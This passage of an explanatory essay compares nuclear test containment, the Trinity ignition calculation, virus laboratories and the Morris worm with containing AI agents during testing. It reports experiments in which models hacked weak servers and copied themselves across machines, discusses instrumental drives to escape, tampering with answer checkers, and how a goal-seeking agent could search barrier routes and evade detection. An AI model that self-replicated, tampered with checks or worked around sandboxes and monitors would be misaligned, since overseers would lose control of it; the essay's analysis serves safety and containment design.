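Within tens of milliseconds, the explosion vaporises the rock around it and creates a bubble of high-pressure gas, mostly steam. The bubble pushes the rock outwards and opens a cavity. Since the amount of gas is more or less fixed, its pressure drops as the cavity grows. After a few tenths of a second, the pressure roughly equals the weight of the rock above, and the cavity stops growing.

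The compressed rock then springs back and locks together around the cavity, much as the stones of an arch hold each other up. Engineers call this a "containment cage". It squeezes inwards harder than the gas pushes outwards, so it closes existing cracks and stops new ones from forming. Most of the radioactive material ends up in molten rock, which collects at the bottom of the cavity and hardens. The steam condenses, and pores in the surrounding rock soak up other gases.

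The hole was an obvious way out, so engineers filled it with layers of gravel and sand separated by solid plugs, a process called *stemming*. They also blocked the measuring cables to stop gas from travelling up inside them.

The usual burial depth in feet was 400 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, with a minimum of 600 feet that applied below about 3.4 kilotons. For a 150-kiloton bomb, the formula gives about 2,100 feet. The radius of the cavity in feet is about 55 times the same cube root, so the formula puts the bomb a little over seven cavity radii below the surface, whatever its yield. As at Bikini, the engineers based the calculation on the largest yield the device could credibly produce, which was often much larger than the expected one.

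### How the burial rule failed

The engineers arrived at this rule by trial and error. On 19 September 1957 they exploded a 1.7-kiloton bomb called Rainier inside a mesa in Nevada. It was the first test designed to stay completely underground, and it did. From it they derived a formula with a factor of 300 instead of 400. The next few tests were deeper than this formula required because it was more convenient to dig tunnels lower in the mesa. The first test at exactly the calculated depth was Blanca, on 30 October 1958, and it blew radioactive material out through the surface.

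The engineers responded by adding a few hundred feet to the depth. They still had no good explanation of why most explosions did not crack the rock all the way up, and early accounts were little more than a "mystical magical membrane". A physical theory came only after more than a decade of underground testing. So the early burial rule was a pattern drawn from very few explosions, and the successes at greater depths had not tested it.

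Baneberry, in December 1970, was the failure that changed how engineers ran these tests, although a 1962 test called Des Moines had released more radioactive material, about 11 million curies. Baneberry is usually described as a 10-kiloton bomb buried about 900 feet down. It vented even though the later formula would have required a depth of only about 860 feet. About 6.7 million curies escaped, roughly 6% of the radioactivity from the explosion, and monitors tracked the material as far as the Canadian border.

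The formula did not include the type of ground around the bomb. At Baneberry, the bomb seems to have been in water-saturated clay, which was too weak to hold a containment cage together. A buried face of hard rock probably reflected the shock back, and a nearby fault gave the gas a path to the surface. Even in 1989, the Office's chapter called the exact cause "a mystery". Investigators had first blamed steam from an undetected water table, but later analysis discredited that explanation.

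The AEC stopped testing for seven months. It reorganised its review panel as the Containment Evaluation Panel and added experts in geology and groundwater. The US Geological Survey began checking each test site for faults, clay, hard basement rock and carbonate rock, which gives off carbon dioxide when heated. Each panel member gave their own judgement of whether the explosion would stay contained, and had to ignore cost, schedule and the value of the experiment. As of 1989, officials had never asked permission for a test that even one member had rated doubtful.

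Releases fell sharply after Baneberry. From 1971 to 1988, all underground tests together released about 54,000 curies of radioactivity, less than 1% of what had escaped from Baneberry. Most of this was released deliberately, for example when engineers ventilated a tunnel to recover equipment. Someone standing at the most exposed point on the site's boundary for every one of these tests would have received, in total, as much radiation as a person normally gets from the environment in 32 minutes.

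But the panel was surprised several times. Four of more than 200 tests leaked because containment failed. One of them, Riola in 1980, had received the top rating from all eight members. Midas Myth in 1984 had also received only top ratings. It contained all its radioactive material, but three hours later the ground above it collapsed and injured several people, one of whom eventually died. Nobody had analysed whether a crater might form, because no tunnel test had produced one before.

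Independent barriers helped when tests failed in ways nobody had foreseen. Most tunnel tests had three nested sections, each designed to contain the explosion if the others failed. In the Mighty Oak test of 1986, hot gas broke through the first two sections and destroyed about $32 million of equipment, but the third section held.

### How far the errors reached

The planners at Bikini were wrong about both the yield and the fallout, and the engineers in Nevada twice chose depths that did not contain the explosion. These accidents might suggest that weapon tests were never really bounded. For the people of Rongelap, that is correct. The calculation that was supposed to keep fallout off their islands failed, and it makes little difference to them that a looser limit held further away.

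The looser limit still explains why the errors did not grow without end. Getting the yield wrong by a factor of 2.5 moved the edge of the blast by only about a third. Once Bravo had exploded, it could produce no more fission products, and those already in the air kept spreading out and decaying. On Johnston Island, 1,765 miles away, the dose from Bravo was 0.11 roentgens, and surveys of Guam found none. Water that the task force took from Rongelap on 3 March was 2 to 25 times over the AEC's operational limit, but samples taken there and at Utirik a week later averaged less than a quarter of the limit.

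Even when diluted, radioactive material from large explosions in the atmosphere exposed almost everyone in the world to a little more radiation, some of it from strontium that settled in growing bones. But the exposure from each test was limited, because each bomb could produce only so much of this material.

The Office of Technology Assessment made the same kind of estimate for a disaster at the Nevada Test Site. A treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. If a bomb of that size vented as badly as one in an open shaft, about 10% of its radioactivity would escape, whatever made the rock fail. That is about 150 million curies, as much as a 15-kiloton explosion above ground would release. It would have been a catastrophe by the standards of 1989, but the United States had already set off 25 explosions at least that large in the open air at the same site.

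The failures were limited enough that the test site and nearly everyone around it survived, so engineers could also learn from them. They learned most of what they knew about dangerous ground, such as wet clay and faults, from tests that surprised them.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also faced a possible hazard that no distance could have contained. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts physicist Edward Teller's worry that a bomb might heat the air enough for atomic nuclei in it to fuse. If the fusion released enough heat to start more fusion in the surrounding air, the reaction could spread around the world. The bomb's own yield would not limit the harm, because the bomb would only start the reaction.

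The physicists settled by calculation whether a bomb could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument for Los Alamos in 1946, in report LA-602. Let G(T) be the rate at which air at temperature T gains energy from fusion, and L(T) the rate at which it loses energy by radiation. A reaction can sustain itself only if G(T) is greater than L(T) at some temperature. To rule it out, the physicists had to show that L(T)/G(T) is greater than 1 at every temperature, however hot the bomb made the air.

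Nitrogen was the main concern, since it makes up most of the air and its nuclei release a lot of energy if they fuse. Nobody had measured how readily they fuse, so the three physicists assumed that every direct hit between two nuclei would cause a reaction. They also assumed that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they thought worth considering, and that all this energy would stay in the air and heat it. But the air would also lose energy. Hot electrons radiate whenever nuclei deflect them, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it.

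Even under these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The narrowest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* puts the temperature inside an exploding weapon at up to 100 million degrees, about a thousand times lower. The physicists also calculated that a bomb would have to heat a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius for the reaction to keep going. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, whereas the bombs dropped on Japan had each fissioned about one kilogram. In a ball of air that large, escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry away more energy, a loss that the factor of 1.6 does not include.

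This was a strict bound and a good one. The physicists used the worst value they considered physically reasonable for the quantity they did not know, and well-established laws governed the rest. In 1979 two physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reexamined the problem with better methods and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. Even if the oceans held twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they do, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

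The assurance looked less complete at the time. The physicists had worked on the problem earlier, but their 1946 report came a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that they knew before Trinity that ignition was impossible. Yet when James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw the flash last longer than he expected, he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Even in 1946, the three physicists admitted at the end of their report that their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support, and they called for more work.

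The factor of 1.6 is a safety margin, not a probability, and it holds only if the calculation is right. An overlooked process or a mistake could invalidate the argument. The Bravo planners also allowed generous margins, but they assumed the wrong shape for the cloud. The ignition argument deserved more trust, mainly because it relied on a few well-understood processes and did not require a forecast of what the bomb or the weather would do. The physicist Percy Bridgman was still uneasy before an underwater test in 1946. He admitted he was no expert in nuclear physics, but he thought an outsider would find the case for taking even a slight risk of such a catastrophe very weak.

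Trinity is probably a closer parallel than Bravo or Baneberry for testing AI in the critical regime. If such a test went badly enough, the harm would spread beyond the laboratory, and nobody could correct the rule and try again. Assurance would have to come from an argument made beforehand, as it did at Trinity for the question of whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But the physicists had equations for how fast hot air loses energy, and they could put an upper limit on the one important quantity they had not measured. Nobody has comparable equations for what a capable agent can achieve, and an agent, unlike nitrogen, might look for gaps in the argument.

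## Can a hazard that multiplies be contained?

Unlike a bomb, which cannot start a self-sustaining reaction in the surrounding air, a virus spreads by using the cells of each new host to make more virus. Some computer programs similarly copy themselves from machine to machine. Neither a virus nor such a program plans anything, but both can do far more harm than the amount that first escaped would suggest.

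### Growth from a single escape

Epidemiologists measure spread with the *reproduction number*, R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. One escaped infection leads to R infections in the next generation and Rⁿ after n generations. Suppose another accident releases a million units of something that cannot multiply. The single infection overtakes it after

n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(R)

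generations. If R is 2, that takes 20 generations. If R is only 1.1, it takes 145, but it still happens.

Making an escape smaller helps surprisingly little when the hazard multiplies. The reactor building in the siting example cut the early release, and so the dose, by a factor of about 12,000. If each infection causes two more (R = 2), the same reduction in escaped infections only delays the epidemic by about 14 generations.

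If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out. One infection then leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R) infections, including itself, which is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. Officials fighting an epidemic therefore try to lower R, for example by vaccinating animals or banning their movement.

An escape can also die out early by chance. In a simple model where infections occur independently, this happens about one time in five when R is 2 and about four times in five when R is 1.1. A laboratory could therefore have several harmless leaks and wrongly conclude that leaks are safe.

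An epidemic eventually stops growing because it runs short of hosts, so the harm has an upper limit. That limit depends on how many hosts live outside the laboratory and hardly at all on how much virus was inside.

### High-containment laboratories

Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses use several layers of protection. Fans keep the air pressure lower inside than outside, so air flows in through any crack. Outgoing air passes through filters that stop at least 99.97% of even the hardest particles to catch. If two such filters in a row worked independently, they would let through about one in eleven million of those particles. Heat or chemicals destroy the virus in waste water. In many laboratories for the deadliest human diseases, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply, and they shower before they leave.

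The siting rules for reactors allowed a small leak, but a virus laboratory cannot sensibly allow one. A single infected cow may be enough to start an epidemic, so the laboratory aims to release no infectious virus.

Nobody can guarantee that a hazard that multiplies will stay contained. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008) reviewed an outbreak that began at a British laboratory site and concluded that it will never be possible to eliminate every risk. Foot-and-mouth disease is highly contagious among cattle, pigs and sheep, and British rules put its virus in the category with the strictest handling conditions.

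### Island laboratories

Some governments have put these laboratories on islands. In 1910 the German scientist Friedrich Loeffler moved his foot-and-mouth research to Riems, in the Baltic, after outbreaks among livestock near his mainland laboratory. The United States began studying the disease on Plum Island, off Long Island, in the 1950s.

An island is a true exclusion zone because the sea around it contains no cattle or pigs, so the foot-and-mouth virus must cross without multiplying. A desert instead protects people by giving a radioactive cloud room to thin out. In 1978 the virus escaped from the laboratory on Plum Island and infected animals in outdoor pens. Staff killed the animals, and the disease did not reach the mainland.

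Virus can escape from an island laboratory on the wind or with staff who take the ferry home. In 1981 the wind probably carried foot-and-mouth virus about 250 kilometres from Brittany to the Isle of Wight. Island laboratories therefore still need air filters, showers and waste treatment, and staff usually have to stay away from livestock for several days after work.

### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright

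Pirbright is in the commuter belt about 60 kilometres from central London. In 2007 two organisations on one site there worked with foot-and-mouth virus. One was the publicly funded Institute for Animal Health, and the other was Merial, a vaccine maker that grew the virus in large volumes. According to Anderson, the government's regulator knew that live virus had probably been entering the drains but relied on a chemical treatment plant to destroy it before the water left the site.

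The drains led to a treatment plant that was supposed to destroy the virus, but they were in poor repair. The most likely explanation for the outbreak is that contaminated water leaked from them into the soil, and vehicles then carried the virus to the area around a farm a few kilometres away.

The site of the release is not in serious dispute. *Transmission pathways of foot-and-mouth disease virus in the United Kingdom in 2007* compared complete virus genomes and found that the outbreak strain descended from one that both laboratories handled. According to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, thought that live virus had probably entered the drains from Merial, but could not say for certain which laboratory was responsible.

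The farmer noticed a sick animal on 29 July, and tests confirmed the disease on 3 August. That evening officials banned livestock movements throughout Great Britain and set up zones three and ten kilometres in radius around the farm. They found a second infected farm nearby three days later. After a month without another case, they declared the outbreak over on 8 September.

Three days later a farmer reported sick animals six kilometres outside the old ten-kilometre zone. Genetic analysis suggested that investigators had missed an infected farm in between, and a routine patrol then found sheep with lesions more than ten days old. The virus had travelled 16 kilometres from the second farm, and at the time of Anderson's review nobody knew how. A formula like the one for reactor sites would not have helped, because a vehicle or an animal can carry a virus that far without diluting it.

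Anderson compares the outbreak with two others that did not start in a laboratory:

| | 1967–68 | 2001 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected source | Imported frozen lamb | Imported animal products | Pirbright site |
| First symptoms to report | Within 4 days | About 3 weeks | Within 4 days |
| Early spread | Up to 24 outbreaks almost at once | At least 57 premises before discovery | One farm |
| Infected premises in total | 2,364 | 2,026 | 8 |
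| Animals killed | 442,000 | Over 4 million | 2,160 |

The 2001 figures show the effect of three weeks of unnoticed spread. But early detection was not enough in 1967, when infected meat had already reached many farms and officials took 24 days to restrict movements across England and Wales. In 2007 they acted within hours, and the small number of livestock in that part of Surrey probably also helped. That November a faulty valve at Merial let live virus into the drains again, but the drains had been improved by then and contained it.

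Investigators have disputed the route of other escapes too. According to the Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report*, Britain's last fatal smallpox case was in 1978, after the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham. The victim, Janet Parker, worked on the floor above. An official inquiry concluded that air had probably carried the virus up through a duct. Experts challenged this explanation in court, and the university was acquitted of breaking safety law.

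### The Morris worm

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a *worm* as a program that can run independently and spread a fully working version of itself to other machines. The best-known early example, the Morris worm, was written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, and appeared on 2 November 1988. It got into computers by exploiting flaws in common programs, guessing passwords, and using connections between machines that trusted each other. It could infect only two families of computer, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until some stopped working.

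Hoy, Brewer and colleagues investigated the incident for the US Congress in *Computer Security* (1989). The first reports came at nine in the evening, and by early morning the worm had spread to research centres across the country. Nobody knows exactly how many of the Internet's roughly 60,000 computers it infected. The press reported about 6,000, apparently because somebody extrapolated from an estimate that 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000.

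Programmers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures less than 12 hours after the worm's discovery, and most sites were rid of it within two days. Many sites had disconnected from the Internet, which protected them but delayed the repairs. The worm did not affect classified government systems, which were physically separate from the Internet, much as an island laboratory is separated from the mainland by the sea.

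The worm destroyed no files, but experts told Hoy and colleagues that with a few changes it could have erased them, or altered them without anyone noticing for weeks. The damage therefore depended on what the program did on each machine as well as how many machines it infected.

### Can AI systems copy themselves?

An AI model is a set of computer files. To copy itself, an agent needs the model's *weights* (the numbers that training produces), software to run them and a suitable machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision.

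AISI tests some of the necessary skills with a set of tasks called RepliBench, including passing the identity checks of financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

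These are separate-effects tests, and AISI does not claim that a model passing them all could replicate itself from start to finish. The models did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection. It had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate itself.

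A newer experiment comes closer to an integral test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately weak test server and install a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Neither model had access to its own weights, so both copied Qwen3.5, whose weights are public.

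Some Qwen models have copied themselves. In one demonstration, the researchers started a Qwen model on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and the new copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and from there to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

The conditions were much easier than real ones. The researchers gave the agents each target's address, and the servers had none of the usual extra defences. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable machines with the right hardware.

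The success rates give a rough reproduction number, R. In a separate series of chained tests, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. If every copy made one attempt and succeeded 6% of the time, R would be 0.06 and the chain would soon die out. But a copy that keeps running can try again. If it could find enough equally weak targets, 17 attempts would produce about one new copy on average, and R would pass 1. R therefore also depends on how many attempts a copy can make before someone shuts it down. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

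### The limit from scarce hardware

Large models run only on computers with powerful graphics processors, which most machines on the Internet lack. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needed two high-end processors. This limits where it can run, much as the Morris worm could run on only two families of computer. An agent that spread quickly would soon run out of suitable machines it could break into, and the owners of the machines it was using might notice the heavy use.

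But this limit is loosening. A smaller Qwen model copied itself in 33% of its runs, more often than the larger one, and needed only one processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. An agent with money could also rent machines instead of breaking into them.

The strongest models are harder to copy, because they may need much more hardware and their developers keep the weights private. That protection may not last long for any given level of ability, since AISI estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best private ones. Scarce hardware is a good reason to doubt that today's systems could spread uncontrollably, but a poor basis for a bound that must also hold for later systems.

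### What multiplication changes

Multiplication undermines the known inventory more than the other three conditions for a bound. Knowing how much virus was at Pirbright would hardly have helped anyone estimate how many animals might die. The number of possible hosts still limits the harm, but that limit is usually far too high to make a test acceptable.

Virus outside a host still weakens with distance and time. In *Contaminated surroundings risk foot and mouth disease spread*, scientists at The Pirbright Institute found that contaminated surroundings could infect animals for up to 14 days after infected cattle were removed. But each new infection restarts that period, and a computer program does not weaken at all. Distance reliably protects people only when it includes a gap the hazard cannot cross, such as a wide enough stretch of sea or a missing network connection.

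A hazard that multiplies still does not search for ways around its barriers. Foot-and-mouth virus escaped through pipes that happened to leak, and the Morris worm could not devise a new way in once programmers had closed the old ones. Evolution is a partial exception because random changes can produce a virus that gets past a vaccine, though without foresight.

There can still be time to respond, but people have to act faster than the hazard spreads. They did so in 2007, and in 1988 they had a working defence against the worm by the next morning. They could rely on that defence to work against every copy. But the agents in Air and colleagues' experiment already found different flaws on different machines, so fixing one flaw might not stop them.

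## What changes when the hazard pursues a goal?

A barrier gives less protection against a hazard that pursues a goal than against one that doesn't, because a hazard with a goal might well try another route when one is blocked. The foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright would not have tried the air filters if the drains had been sound.

### What counts as pursuing a goal

A system is *goal-directed* to the extent that it chooses actions for their expected effect on an objective. Let U be a measure of how well an outcome meets the objective. For each action a, the system estimates the expected value of U given a, then takes the action with the highest estimate, or one close to it. If one way to the objective is blocked, the system looks for another. A dammed river may also flow around the dam, but it only follows the slope of the ground, even into a hollow from which it never reaches the sea.

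This definition requires neither malice nor consciousness. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines a highly intelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on an island. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to an end, which can serve almost any goal. He also warns against attributing human feelings to machines.

*Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe*, an argument published on the Alignment Forum, gives a more precise definition. A goal is purely about outcomes if you can judge whether it was achieved from how the world ended up, without knowing which actions led there. Most real tasks add constraints. In chess, checkmate is the outcome, and the rules limit how a player may reach it.

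Goal-directedness also comes in degrees. A walking robot may recover from a gentle poke but not from being knocked to the ground. A system is more goal-directed if it can get around more kinds of obstacles, and a containment barrier is one kind of obstacle.

### How an ordinary objective leads to the barrier

An agent can have a reason to escape even if nobody tells it to. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the harmless goal of winning at chess gives it a reason to break into computers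 and rob banks.

Bostrom calls the general claim the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He dislikes the word "drive" for these aims. People file tax returns because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, even though they have no drive to file.

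Even a modest goal may not limit what an agent does. An agent asked for exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, if it had no better use for them. But Bostrom adds that acquiring resources is not always worthwhile, for instance if competitors already hold them. He also thinks that an agent's intermediate aims are easier to predict than the plan it will use to achieve them. Someone designing a barrier therefore has reason to expect the agent to try to get through it, but doesn't know where it will try.

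Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support the argument. This is a real gap in an argument about all possible goals, but a containment test raises the narrower question of whether getting past the barrier would make the agent more likely to succeed at its assigned task. It clearly would if the task is to solve a problem and the answer is on another machine.

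A more practical objection is that present systems may not have goals in this sense. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a project at Utrecht University, objects to the idea that existing AIs are goal-seekers for which the end always justifies the means. Ordinary chess programs support the objection, because they search only through legal moves and not through actions outside the game, such as robbing a bank for useful money. *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* itself concedes that the AI systems of 2024 did not seem dangerously capable and goal-directed. Models such as GPT-4 often failed when they met unfamiliar obstacles.

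Persistent search is arguably enough to make an agent hard to contain, whether or not anything inside it deserves to be called a goal. Developers train a system by having it attempt many tasks and reinforcing whatever led to success. There are far too many obstacles for the system to learn a separate response to each one. Learning a general method for finding ways around them takes less computation, and the method also works on obstacles that were not in the training. So training on hard tasks favours persistent search. An agent that can run any command on a computer, like those Air and colleagues tested, has far more options to search than a chess program.

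Developers can also train agents to leave barriers alone. *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* does not rule this out but argues that simple prohibitions tend to have loopholes. For example, a ban on false statements still allows true statements that mislead.

Training can also produce good behaviour for the wrong reason. Suppose developers penalise an agent whenever it tampers with the program that checks its answers. The agent may learn not to tamper, or it may learn the false belief that tampering doesn't work. Its behaviour in training would look the same in either case, but an agent with the false belief might start tampering once it discovered that tampering works. Good behaviour in training is therefore some evidence of how an agent will behave later, but it does not put an upper limit on the harm the agent could do.

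### A thousand routes through a barrier

Suppose there are 1,000 possible routes through a barrier, and each has a 0.1% chance of being open, independently of the others. A hazard that meets one route at random gets out 0.1% of the time. A hazard that tries k different routes gets out with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

where p is the chance that any one route is open. With p = 0.001 and k = 1,000, P is about 63%. To get this back down to 0.1%, the builders would have to reduce the chance that each route is open from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

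Steam in a containment building pushes on every crack at once. Harmless air leaks through the same cracks, so an engineer can test the building by pumping it full of air and measuring how much escapes. The gas at Baneberry seems to have reached the surface along a fault, without searching for one. An agent can search for routes, and it might pick a lock or ask someone to open the door. The number of routes depends on what the agent can think of and carry out, so a test with a less capable agent may miss some of them.

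The 63% figure depends on the flaws being independent, and real flaws often have a common cause. Suppose the 1,000 routes consist of 20 groups of 50, and all the routes in a group use the same piece of software, so they are either all open or all shut. Each route still has a 0.1% chance of being open, but a hazard that tries them all gets out only about 2% of the time. When it does, at least 50 routes are open.

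Other patterns are worse. If there is a one in ten chance that the builders made a general mistake that gives each route a 1% chance of being open, and every route is otherwise shut, the searching hazard gets out about 10% of the time. If exactly one route is always open and nobody knows which, it always gets out. In all of these cases, a hazard that meets one route at random gets out 0.1% of the time, so the builders cannot find out which case they are in by measuring how often random hazards escape.

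Early detection can help a great deal. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting the operators, who then stop the test before the next attempt. If the hazard has plenty of routes to try, its chance of escaping before they stop it is roughly

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With d = 1%, the chance of escape falls from 63% to about 9%. With d = 10%, it falls to about 1%.

| Barrier with 1,000 routes | Hazard meets one route at random | Hazard tries every route |
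|---|---|---|
| Independent flaws, no detection | 0.1% | 63% |
| 20 groups of 50 that open or shut together | 0.1% | 2% |
| One chance in ten of a general mistake | 0.1% | 10% |
| Exactly one route always open | 0.1% | 100% |
| Independent flaws, 1% detection per failed attempt | 0.1% | 9% |
| Independent flaws, 10% detection per failed attempt | 0.1% | 1% |

The detection figures apply when the hazard has to try a route to find out whether it is open. An agent may be able to find out without trying the route, for example by reading the documentation of the software around it. Suppose it can check 900 of the 1,000 routes this way, and the operators notice every attempt on the other 100. It still gets out about 59% of the time, because it tries a route only once it knows that route will work. Detection therefore helps most when the operators can also notice the agent checking routes.

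### Several barriers in a row

Suppose a laboratory adds two more barriers, for a total of three. Each barrier has 1,000 possible routes through it, and each route has a 0.1% chance of being open, independently of the others. A hazard that meets one random route at each barrier will get through all three once in a billion tries. But if the hazard can try all 1,000 routes at each barrier, it will get through each one about 63% of the time and all three about 25% of the time.

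The barriers may not be independent either. The correct formula for three barriers is

P(all fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given that 1 failed) × P(3 fails, given that 1 and 2 failed).

Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that a single stolen password opens all three barriers. The chance that they all fail is then at least one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the one in a billion given by multiplying their separate failure rates. So although shared flaws reduce the chance that at least one route through a single barrier is open, they raise the chance that successive barriers all fail.

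Reactor engineers know that one event can disable several barriers at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. An agent can also use what it gains at one barrier against the next. Getting past the first may give it a password for the second, or a description of it. A failure rate measured by testing the second barrier alone doesn't account for this.

### Safety and security

*Safety* engineering deals with hazards that do not adapt to the defences, such as earthquakes and worn-out valves, while *security* engineering deals with people who study the defences before choosing where to attack. An engineer can measure how often a lock fails from wear, but if a trick can open it, its failure rate depends on who knows the trick.

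A standard tool of nuclear safety is *probabilistic risk assessment*. Analysts list the ways an accident could happen, then estimate the probability and consequences of each. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a form of it for terrorism, often using the formula

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the harm if it succeeds.

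In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised the formula for ignoring correlations between its three factors. He also argued that analysts can misjudge risk if they assign probabilities to the actions of intelligent opponents instead of modelling how those opponents adapt. He preferred models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly.

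*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives examples of how ordinary risk analysis goes wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard, so he picks the third. The ranking is wrong because the attacker used it to choose his attack, whereas an earthquake doesn't change in response to a forecast.

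Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem. In another example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Ordinary analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B, which saves an expected 540,000 lives.

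But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. Then 40% of the time he learns that it won't, and tries A instead. Protecting lightly against both now saves 576,000 lives, 480,000 of them in the cases where he uses B and 96,000 in the cases where he uses A. The defender's initial probabilities were correct, but the defender wrongly assumed that the attacker would act on the same information.

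Past results can mislead the defender too. In the table, Brown and Cox give invented success rates for two kinds of attack.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of attacker succeed more often with B. A looks more dangerous in the last row only because the elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A, and if this pushes the elite attackers towards B, their success rate will roughly double. Brown and Cox add, in a reply to a critic, that asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't.

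If an AI agent fails to escape a sandbox in 1,000 runs, the testers have learned only about the methods it chose in those runs. It may choose others after they change the sandbox or give it a task that makes escape more useful.

The terrorism examples apply to an agent under test even if it intends no harm, because they depend only on the attacker gathering information before choosing what to do. An agent does this during ordinary work, whenever it reads an error message and tries something else.

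Security engineers have one advantage: a hazard that can reason may be deterred. If the attacker in the example can find out whether each attack will work, 28% of the time he learns that neither will and doesn't attack. An agent that expects its operators to catch it may likewise not try to breach the barrier. Detection figures therefore understate the value of good monitoring, although monitoring doesn't help against an agent that has found a route nobody is watching.

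### Prisons and guarded reactors

The best objection to this argument is that societies already confine intelligent hazards. Prisoners can be as clever as their guards, they have years to look for weak points, and many want to leave, yet most stay inside.

Prisons can do this because people know roughly what a human can do. Nobody can jump over a six-metre wall or squeeze through a gap two centimetres wide. Prisoners act at the same speed as guards, so guards often have time to notice an escape attempt and respond. If a prisoner does get out, the harm he can do is limited because he is still one person, who can be in only one place at a time and has to eat.

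Nuclear power stations offer a closer comparison, because regulators specify the attacker that the guards must be able to defeat, called the *design basis threat*. According to the NRC, it has been in the regulations since 1979. eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* now describes well-trained people who are willing to die and know which equipment to destroy. They may attack in several groups at once, with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicle bombs, and they may have help from inside. The regulation also includes a cyber attack. Details such as the number of attackers are secret.

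The NRC's *Design Basis Threat*, a rule published in 2007, explains how the agency chose these attributes. NRC staff looked at tactics that potential attackers had used, discussed or trained for. To set the number of attackers, they analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the few very large ones. The rule does not claim to cover the worst case, because "there is no theoretical limit to what attack scenarios can be conceived".

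The specified attacker also depends on what the NRC can reasonably ask guards to do. About 820 of the 919 comments on the draft rule asked the NRC to consider barriers against aircraft, such as a shield of steel beams and cables. The NRC declined, reasoning that shooting down aircraft takes military weapons and is the government's job. It still required plants to prepare to limit the damage from a crash.

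The NRC tests the guards with mock attackers who have the specified attributes and look for weak points in each site's defences. In 2025, inspectors rated 30 of 33 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

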